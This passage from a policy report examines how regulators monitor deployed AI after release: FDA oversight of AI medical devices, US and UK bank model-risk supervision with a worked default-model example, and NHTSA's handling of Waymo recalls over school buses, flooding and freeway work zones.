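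The update would have passed under a slightly different protocol. If the maker had pooled the results from both types of scanner, sensitivity would have been 531 out of 600, or 88.5%, and the lower end of the interval would have been 85.9%, which passes. If the limit had applied to the measured sensitivity instead of the lower end of the interval, 85% would also have passed. An FDA reviewer therefore has to examine the protocol's wording as closely as the limit it sets.

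The plan also governs only changes the maker decides to make, however it is worded. If a hospital's patients change and the maker does nothing, the plan does not apply, no matter how far accuracy falls. A maker could promise to retrain when monitoring shows a decline of a certain size, but that works only if the monitoring detects the decline.

### What the FDA has asked since 2025

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI devices, covering them from design to maintenance. The 67-page draft includes examples of the documents makers should submit, according to Al-Faruque's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (2025). The FDA expects developers to set up monitoring that can identify problems such as drift, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

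That expectation does not legally bind makers, because FDA guidance contains only recommendations, and this guidance is still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the second-tier list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has since moved it to the top tier for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

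On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the topics included performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessment. The FDA also asked how organisations respond when performance degrades. Practitioners had raised much the same questions in NIST's workshops a few months earlier, so it seems that neither the regulator nor the people it regulates had a settled answer.

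In August 2026 the FDA asked further questions in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including their monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions and stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to the law firm Katten, one idea in it is that makers may need to monitor the foundation model underneath their product as well as their own model. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, often from another company. If that company updates it, the medical device can change without its maker doing anything, and a change control plan is little help with a change the maker did not know about.

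The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the telemedicine group ATA Action supported change control plans and wanted makers to be accountable for their devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. RAPS also reports that members of an FDA advisory committee had earlier suggested more concrete measures for generative AI, including periodic reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors.

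The most practical development of 2026 was the FDA's contract with ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in use, which ECRI (2026) announced in December. Yesil reports that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results are not expected soon. ECRI had already opened its own problem-reporting network to reports of AI errors in August (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*).

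The contract could give the FDA the group-level figures that event reports lack. However, participation will be voluntary, and the hospitals that volunteer probably have more data staff and better-run AI than those that don't. If so, the dashboards will make devices look more reliable than they are in the average hospital.

### Should makers have to report performance?

The argument for compulsory reporting is that the FDA will mostly learn about a gradual decline in a device's accuracy by luck unless someone has to count correct and incorrect results and report the totals.

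Proposals differ in how much they would require. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every quarter whether they have substantially updated a device's training data or the conditions of its use have changed. This would take little effort and help a regulator decide which devices to examine. But the reports would cover only changes the maker knows about, as the researchers acknowledge, and a report that a device has moved to a different kind of hospital does not show whether it works there.

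Lee and colleagues raise a tougher option, in which a clearance expires unless the maker supplies data confirming that the device works. Makers currently have an incentive not to collect data, because without it they have nothing bad to report. Under this option, they would need the data to keep selling the device.

Cost is the most common objection, and it can be roughly estimated. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 1,380 labelled patients when 5% have the disease. If a doctor needs five minutes to label each one, that is 115 hours. Checking each of 1,600 devices once a year would take 184,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 doctors. That seems affordable for a whole country, although detecting a fall of five points would take nearly four times as long, and some diagnoses need a biopsy or months of follow-up.

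The figure is low because it assumes one check per device, shared among all the hospitals that use it. With 100 hospitals, each would label about 14 patients. But pooled data can only reveal a decline that affects most hospitals. If the 100 hospitals were of equal size and sensitivity fell by ten points at one of them, the average would fall by only a tenth of a point. To find local failures, each hospital would have to label its own 1,380 patients, and the objection about cost would then be serious.

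A regulator can track a device's sensitivity and specificity without seeing patients' records, which makes privacy easier to protect. It needs only four totals: how many patients with the disease the device flagged and how many it missed, and how many patients without the disease it flagged and how many it correctly did not. Totals for small groups can still identify people, so a hospital with two patients over 90 would have to combine them with a larger group. Privacy is harder to protect after a device's performance declines, because investigators need the images themselves to find the cause.

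The strongest objection is that some hospitals may not have enough staff for the work. Hospitals hold the data on outcomes, so a duty placed on makers soon becomes work for hospital staff. A large teaching hospital may have a team for this, while a small rural one may have a single IT manager. If a rule made hospitals pay, smaller ones could give up useful devices or report unchecked numbers.

Even good figures are of little use if nobody can act on them. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide, before they start using a device, who has the authority to take it offline. He also doubted the value of nominal human review, since a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors.

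These objections justify limiting a reporting duty, but not forgoing one. The FDA could begin with devices whose errors are dangerous and where ordinary care reveals the correct answer, such as software that looks for fractures or collapsed lungs. Makers could pay hospitals for the labelling and submit pooled totals once a year, with separate figures for any hospital large enough to supply them. This scheme would miss declines in device performance at small hospitals, which would still depend on their own checks.

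## How US bank supervisors examine models in use

A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, so it can check a credit model's predictions against actual outcomes without paying experts to label cases. Bank supervisors also have better access than most regulators, because their examiners routinely inspect banks' internal records. In the United States, three federal agencies share bank supervision with state regulators: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

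On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued joint guidance on models, known as SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines model risk as the "potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", such as loan losses or errors in a bank's accounts. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such a theory.

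Even an accurate model can carry high model risk if a bank misuses it. For example, a model that accurately predicts defaults on car loans may poorly predict defaults on small-business loans.

### How a bank checks a model

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank urgently needs the model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely until then.

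Validation includes a review of conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict loan defaults using loans from 2012 to 2019, when US unemployment was falling. A reviewer could object that the data contain no recession before the model scores any applicants. For models with no theory that a reviewer can easily examine, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.

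Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. A common form is back-testing, in which the bank checks old forecasts against later defaults. In lending, this can miss errors because the bank learns only whether the applicants it accepted repaid. If the model wrongly rejects 500 people who would have repaid, the default figures will not show it.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. It can start before any loan defaults, for instance by comparing this year's applicants with last year's. If results stay outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

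### A default model in a recession

Suppose a bank has 40,000 personal loans and loses $5,000 on each default (all figures in this example are invented). Its model uses borrowers' incomes, debts and payment histories to forecast how many loans will default each quarter. The bank divides actual defaults by forecast defaults and has decided in advance to review the model if the ratio rises above 1.25 or falls below 0.80.

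| Quarter | Economy | Model's forecast | Forecast after adjustment | Actual defaults | Actual ÷ forecast used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | 200 | None | 206 | 1.03 |
| 2 | Unemployment starts to rise | 204 | None | 245 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Recession | 210 | None | 315 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Recession | 220 | 322 | 354 | 1.10 |
| 7 | Recovery | 215 | 314 | 236 | 0.75 |
| 9 | Recovery, new model | 225 | None | 232 | 1.03 |

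In the third quarter the ratio passes 1.25, with 105 more defaults than forecast, and the bank has set aside $525,000 too little. The threshold was probably too high. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move a count of 204 by about 14 (its square root), so the 41 extra defaults in the second quarter were already unusual. A threshold of 1.15 would have prompted a review one quarter earlier, and in stable times chance alone would push the ratio above 1.15 in fewer than one quarter in 50.

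The bank then looks for the source of the extra defaults. Among hotel and restaurant workers the model forecast 40 and 124 occurred. Among everyone else it forecast 170 and 191 occurred. Building a new model will take more than a year, so the bank applies an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to a model's output. It multiplies the forecast for hotel and restaurant workers by 3 and the forecast for everyone else by 1.1. For the fourth quarter this gives

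42 × 3 + 178 × 1.1 = 322.

Multiplying every forecast by 1.5 would have given a similar total, 330. But it would have made most borrowers look much riskier than they were, and the bank might have refused them loans.

After the adjustment, the fourth-quarter ratio is a healthy 1.10. Without it, the ratio would have been 1.61, so the model itself had worsened. An examiner would see the decline only in the unadjusted figures.

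By the seventh quarter, hotels are hiring again, but the bank has not removed the overlay. It sets aside $390,000 for 78 defaults that do not happen, and the ratio falls below the lower threshold. The unadjusted forecast would have been more accurate. An overlay therefore needs an end date or a stated condition for removing it.

Meanwhile, engineers have been building a replacement that also uses the borrower's industry and local unemployment. They test it on quarters they left out of the training data, and colleagues who did not build it review their work. The new model takes over in the ninth quarter and does well. This is only weak evidence that it will do well in the next recession, because the engineers had data from only one recession, which may have hit an unusual mix of industries.

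### Which models get the closest scrutiny

A large bank may have hundreds of models and cannot examine all of them this closely. Under SR 26-2, the effort a bank puts into a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, for example the value of the loans it covers. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

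The bank itself judges whether a model is material, largely from its own point of view. Suppose a model for a small loan programme starts to reject many applicants who would have repaid. The bank loses little money, so it may rate the model immaterial even though the error matters a great deal to those applicants. Fair-lending law protects only those whose rejections are discriminatory.

The agencies also expect sound practice to include assessing aggregate risk, which arises when several models share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose a bank's models for mortgages, credit cards and personal loans each have a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three instead fail whenever their shared unemployment forecast is badly wrong, and only then, the chance is one in 20. Validators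 who review each model separately could rate each one's risk as modest and miss the higher chance of joint failure.

A bank also needs what the agencies call effective challenge, which is criticism of a model by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. If a validator spots that the training data contain no recession, but the head of lending can ignore the validator, the challenge is not effective. An examiner can look in the records for evidence of effective challenge, such as a model that the bank delayed or restricted because a reviewer objected.

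Banks buy many models from vendors, who may keep the code, data and method secret. SR 26-2 applies the same principles to these models. A bank should understand how the model works and performs, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, document any customisation, and keep comparing forecasts with outcomes. Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether a model is conceptually sound, but the bank can still check forecasts against its own repayment records. A bank can check outcomes more easily than a hospital with a proprietary sepsis alarm can, because a missed payment is much less open to interpretation than a diagnosis.

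### What COVID-19 did to bank models

The best-documented account is an August 2020 survey described in the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). The results cover 26 banks holding about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or roughly nine, said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The Bank of England thought the likely reason was a downturn that nobody could have forecast from economic data or past patterns alone, and called for more continuous monitoring and validation.

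Banks in the survey could describe an effect only as small or large, so the results do not show how serious the damage was or how much money was involved. The results also depend on each bank's ability to notice a decline, so a bank with poor monitoring may have reported no problem.

Models that forecast loan losses tended to be too pessimistic in 2020. The largest banks set aside $252.1 billion for bad loans in the second quarter and later revised the figure down, according to *Strange new world of Covid economics upends loan-loss models*. In earlier recessions, people who lost their jobs often stopped paying their debts. In 2020, governments and lenders helped many of them keep paying. The OCC (2021) reported that assistance and stimulus programmes had "suppressed past-due levels".

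Support can therefore make a sound forecast look wrong, just as treatment can make a sound sepsis alarm look false. A model retrained on these data may learn that borrowers who lose their jobs usually repay, and it would then forecast too few defaults once support ends.

Retraining can also cause the opposite error. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024) tested several models by repeatedly training them on data up to a given year and forecasting the next. After mortgage defaults jumped in 2020, all the models produced very high worst-case loss estimates for 2021. During the earlier financial crisis, the simpler linear models overestimated extreme losses, then underestimated them, then overestimated them again. Updating a model every year therefore does not guarantee that it will suit the following year.

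Many banks relied on overlays instead. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2021), found that the pandemic had pushed models for expected credit losses "outside their boundaries". Banks made more manual adjustments, which affected the final loss figures in different ways. Two years later, the EBA reported in a follow-up that overlays, which were meant to be temporary, were becoming an integral part of how banks estimate losses. It also found that setting them still involved too much judgement, and that many banks needed to invest more in back-testing, which could show whether the overlays worked.

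### What the US guidance leaves out

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to smaller banks that have unusually many or complex models, or that do business outside traditional community banking. Most US banks are far below that size. State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have partly filled the gap. Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

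A more serious limit is that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. If the bank in the example had set no threshold, an examiner could not criticise it for that alone. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC defined that term uniformly for enforcement, as part of an effort to focus examiners on material financial risks, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026). An examiner would probably find it easier to act on a large loss than on a lack of records that might have helped the bank foresee it.

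SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. A chatbot that summarises loan applications for the person who decides on them, for example, is outside the guidance. The guidance does cover other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that predicts defaults.

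In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could cause, not to technical sophistication. In one of its examples, a simple rule-based agent with permission to initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This is a useful correction, because many fixed-rule systems do not count as models under SR 26-2.

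The framework nearly covers resilience in the broad sense. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, continue its business and recover. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. However, the law firm notes that the framework creates no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks, so these steps are optional.

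The agencies also promised to ask the public about model risk and banks' use of AI. In April 2026 the OCC said this request would come "in the near future", but it had apparently still not appeared by early December. By June 2026, regulators were questioning banks about AI privately, according to unnamed sources in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies had issued a similar public request in March 2021, which covered fraud prevention and lending decisions among other uses (Reg Report, *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting*, 2021).

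### The UK approach and stress tests for AI

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, takes a firmer and broader position. It treats its 2023 principles on model risk, SS1/23, as a supervisory expectation. They apply whatever technology a bank uses, but Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI. The PRA has since discussed explainability, independent validation and ongoing monitoring of AI models with the chief risk officers of large firms.

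The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for more in January 2026, when it urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, to run AI-specific stress tests and abandon what it called a "wait and see" approach, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes the committee's finding that neither regulator was running AI-specific cyber or market stress tests.

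In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor describes a severe recession and each bank calculates what it would lose. This can reveal a weak model before a recession happens. The old default model in the example did not use unemployment as an input, so its forecast would have stayed almost the same in a scenario with 10% unemployment, which alone should have worried the bank.

The committee was considering a different danger, a market shock that automated systems set off together. Suppose ten firms each sell $100 million of shares whenever their trading software predicts a fall. If they use ten different models, perhaps two firms sell on the same day, but if they all use copies of one model, all ten may sell, and $1 billion of sales could push prices down further. This could happen even if every copy had passed its own firm's validation. Under SR 26-2, each bank should consider risks that its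 own models share, but no bank can see what its competitors' models will do, so only a supervisor could test for risks shared across firms.

Breeden rejected the "wait and see" label but did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank of England is analysing AI scenarios to inform its existing stress tests and adding them to cyber and operational tests. It is also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when the agents would herd. Its Financial Policy Committee judged in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. If they do, the simulations need to be ready before trading agents are widespread.

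### The case for and against flexibility

The US agencies' main argument is that banks differ. A lender with three simple models does not need the procedures of a bank with hundreds, and a practice that works at one may fail at the other. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the emphasis on tailoring to 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. Banks can also treat guidance as a rule. In 2025 the OCC had to explain that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests some had thought it did.

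American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that AI changes quickly and that SR 26-2 recognises the risk of *not* using models. This risk is real, since a bank does not become safer by keeping an outdated default-prediction model to avoid a year of paperwork on its replacement.

Critics reply that the agencies have withdrawn where banks most need help. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI, particularly agentic AI, themselves. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it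 harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

A bank of any size, with any technology, can set a threshold in advance, keep the unadjusted forecasts beside the adjusted ones, and record when an overlay will end. The agencies' case for flexibility does not extend to these basic records, although it does apply to the choice of threshold, since no supervisor could sensibly set a ratio of 1.25 for every loan portfolio. The records take little effort to keep, and an examiner needs them to tell a working model from one that staff are correcting by hand every quarter. Examiners can ask for them today, but under SR 26-2 they have no grounds to object if a bank has none.

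## Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and school buses

Companies have less choice about records in road safety than under the US banking guidance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can demand a company's records and seek fines if the company withholds them. Its dealings with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have produced an unusually detailed public account of an AI system that handled some conditions badly.

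Waymo develops the driving software and runs the taxis, so it is both provider and deployer. It owns every vehicle, can review what each one did and can update the whole fleet within days. A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm can do none of this. Waymo's software drives with nobody on board ready to take over, but only within its operational design domain, the places and conditions for which Waymo has approved it.

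### What US law requires

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a vehicle before it goes on the road. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and barely address how software should drive. States decide whether a driverless service may operate. Federal law does not require a safety case, whereas the UN rules of 2026 require one along with monitoring in service. Federal regulators therefore oversee driving software mainly after its release.

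A standing order from 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the regulator that day and filed the required report five days later, and the regulator opened an investigation, according to NHTSA (2026). But the order does not cover a car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone, because that is not a crash. The regulator opened its school-bus investigation because of a news report.

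Such an investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which officials can send the company detailed questions. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo about the school buses. It requested the software version and location for each incident, video from at least 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after, recordings of any help from remote staff, all related tests, and any relevant changes planned for the next 120 days. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which officials need to know to calculate a failure rate. A company that fails to answer risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

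A company must recall vehicles if it finds a safety defect, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. As with medical software, a recall may involve only an update. If officials doubt that the repair worked, they can open a recall query, which may lead to another recall.

### How an update made cars drive past school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars apparently handled this correctly until the company changed another part of the software. The dates below come mainly from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

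| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the software version with the fault |
| Mid-September | The version reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on too early |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent fix |
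| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The software already had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The August version changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The November fix stopped this feature from overriding the requirement to wait.

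A test of the new prediction method alone might have shown an improvement, because the fault appeared only when an older rule used its predictions. To catch the fault before release, Waymo would have had to test the complete new version on recorded or simulated encounters with school buses, even though nobody had meant to change how the cars behaved around them.

Waymo's monitoring caught the first case, and the company repaired the software eight weeks later, which is fast by the standards of medical devices. But Waymo kept its cars running near schools during those weeks. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered some 16 million miles before the repair.

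By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children board and leave buses. That day, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo decided on the recall eight days after the email but refused to suspend service in school districts, because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

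Waymo had finished installing the fix three weeks before it filed the recall, so the filing led to no further changes to the cars. The recall put the cause, the dates and Waymo's claim of a complete repair on the public record, where officials could later check the claim against what happened.

### Whether the school-bus repair worked

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes these events based on video. The school district reported another incident two days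 later.

The January failure had a different source from those in the autumn. The software stopped the car correctly, but the person who was supposed to resolve its uncertainty gave the wrong answer. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes the violation to human error in its headline, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Investigators could still ask why the software let one mistaken reply override what the car's sensors detected. A regulator who checked only the repaired rule would have missed this other way for the same violation to happen.

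On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, without finding whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents officials identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA treats the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so the public does not know how many violations followed the fix.

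Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so it did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 afterwards. If the later ones were spread over 35 school weeks, the rate fell from 2.2 a week to 0.9. If they all happened in the first 12 school weeks, the rate rose to 2.5. Growth in the fleet would complicate the comparison further, so the number of encounters with school buses is important.

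Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations can miss violations, because each one requires a witness or a camera, and an official who acts on the evidence. Waymo's recall filing listed 12 citations related to the fault across all its cities, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by late November. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

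A long run of encounters without a violation would be better proof. If the chance of a violation is *p* per encounter, the chance of *n* encounters in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 ends in a violation, Waymo would need about 30,000 consecutive encounters without one. If the fleet met 500 stopped buses a day, that would take 60 school days. Someone would have to check the recordings independently of the software, because a car that fails to recognise a school bus will not log an encounter. Strictly, each new software version also restarts the count, although simulation could shorten the wait.

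### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and says that they "may slow but not stop" in response to floodwater on higher-speed roads. The cars detected the water, so they would have passed a test of detection alone. Regulators would also need to test whether the car stops in time at the speeds people drive on that road.

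The filing covers software going back to March 2022, so the flooding fault seems to have been present but unnoticed for years, whereas the school-bus fault appeared with a particular update. Comparing each new version with the last would not have revealed the flooding fault. Waymo would have needed to test its cars in dangerous conditions they had rarely or never met, for instance by staging a flood on a test track.

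Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. The filing calls the restriction an interim remedy, and in May Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

This kind of restriction is useful because it doesn't depend on the faulty software, but someone has to know where water will collect. A forecast can warn of a storm but not of a burst water main, which can flood a road on a dry day. The regulator should therefore treat the restriction as temporary and ask separately for evidence about the final repair.

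### When a stopped car is in the way

In the next large flood, a Waymo car caused almost the opposite problem by stopping. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street and flooded two lanes. The car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only lanes other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Elsewhere in the city, a passenger had spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times, and could no longer reach customer support. Waymo then suspended service for the rest of the day.

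The April recall concerned higher-speed roads, so these events do not show that its remedy failed. The car on Oak Street stopped, as the one in San Antonio should have, but it stopped in a live lane, which created another hazard. A complete fallback also needs a way to get the car out of the road. Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service before the next storm, five days later, according to Local News Matters' *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). The pause prevented stranded cars but left passengers to find another ride.

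A power cut on 20 December 2025 left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco, and nobody could have paused Waymo's service in advance. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. Waymo said that so many requests came at once that replies were delayed, and cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended the service and resumed it the next day. It then announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed with less delay. California's regulators said they were looking into the episode.

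A rough calculation shows how quickly remote help can become overloaded (the figures are invented). Suppose 600 cars are on the road and the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once an hour, which makes 10 requests a minute, and nobody waits long. In a power cut, each car reaches a doubtful junction after every five minutes of driving. The staff still answer only 40 requests a minute, so each car gets one answer every

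600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes.

It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other ten. At any moment, about 400 of the 600 cars are standing at junctions.

Doubling the staff would cut the average wait to two and a half minutes. Halving the number of requests would do nearly as well, since each car would then drive for ten minutes between requests and wait for five. Either way, the company has to plan for the whole fleet needing help at once, because a power cut causes the same trouble for every car. A regulator could ask for the longest delay in a drill where most of the fleet requests help together, since an average response time from ordinary days would be of little use.

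Restarting after a power cut is also easier to justify than restarting after a software fault, because once power returns, the cars are again driving in conditions for which Waymo approved them. But the weakness remains, so resuming service does not show that the fleet could handle another outage. Waymo would have to repeat the drill with the updated software to show that.

### Lifting a restriction too early

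In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software because a car might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed an update to detect such zones. Its cars were back on freeways by October.

CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), citing the new recall documents, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. One car also tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed another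 recall, for 4,488 vehicles. It was again working on a remedy at the end of November.

California acted on a pattern of behaviour without waiting for someone to be hurt, which seems right because road workers have little protection from a car at freeway speed. It would have been better still to require evidence before the cars returned. For example, Waymo could have driven past a few hundred closed lanes with a safety driver on board and shown the state the results before carrying passengers without one.

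A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not follow police officers' directions at junctions. Waymo had installed a fix before filing this recall, as it had with the school-bus recall. Given what happened after the school-bus fix, officials have reason to ask for on-road results as well as the installation date.

A restriction works better when the company can recognise the condition beforehand. A company can easily keep its cars off freeways, which are on every map, and fairly easily keep them off the streets during a forecast storm. School buses stop on ordinary streets, so a restriction to keep cars away from them would have to cover certain hours or whole neighbourhoods, which is probably one reason Waymo resisted it.

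### Why a good average can hide a serious failure

Waymo defends its record mainly by citing its crash rate. In September 2026 it said its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to CarScoops. Waymo has generally calculated such figures by dividing its crashes by the miles its cars drove without a person at the wheel, then comparing that rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, drawn largely from police records.

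A gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the method, but its exact size is less certain. Waymo calculates the figure itself. People do not report every crash to the police, so analysts must adjust the human benchmark, and serious crashes are so rare that a handful can change the result. The figure also combines many software versions, including any that had a fault for only two months. Waymo's cars are off the road in some of the worst weather, when many people still drive. Suspending service during a flood improves safety, but regulators cannot learn from it how the cars drive on flooded roads.

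Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles on ordinary roads and 10,000 miles on flooded fast roads (again with invented figures).

| Roads | Miles | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Serious crashes with robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 million | 40 | 2 |
| Flooded and fast | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | About 200 million | 40.1 | 3 |

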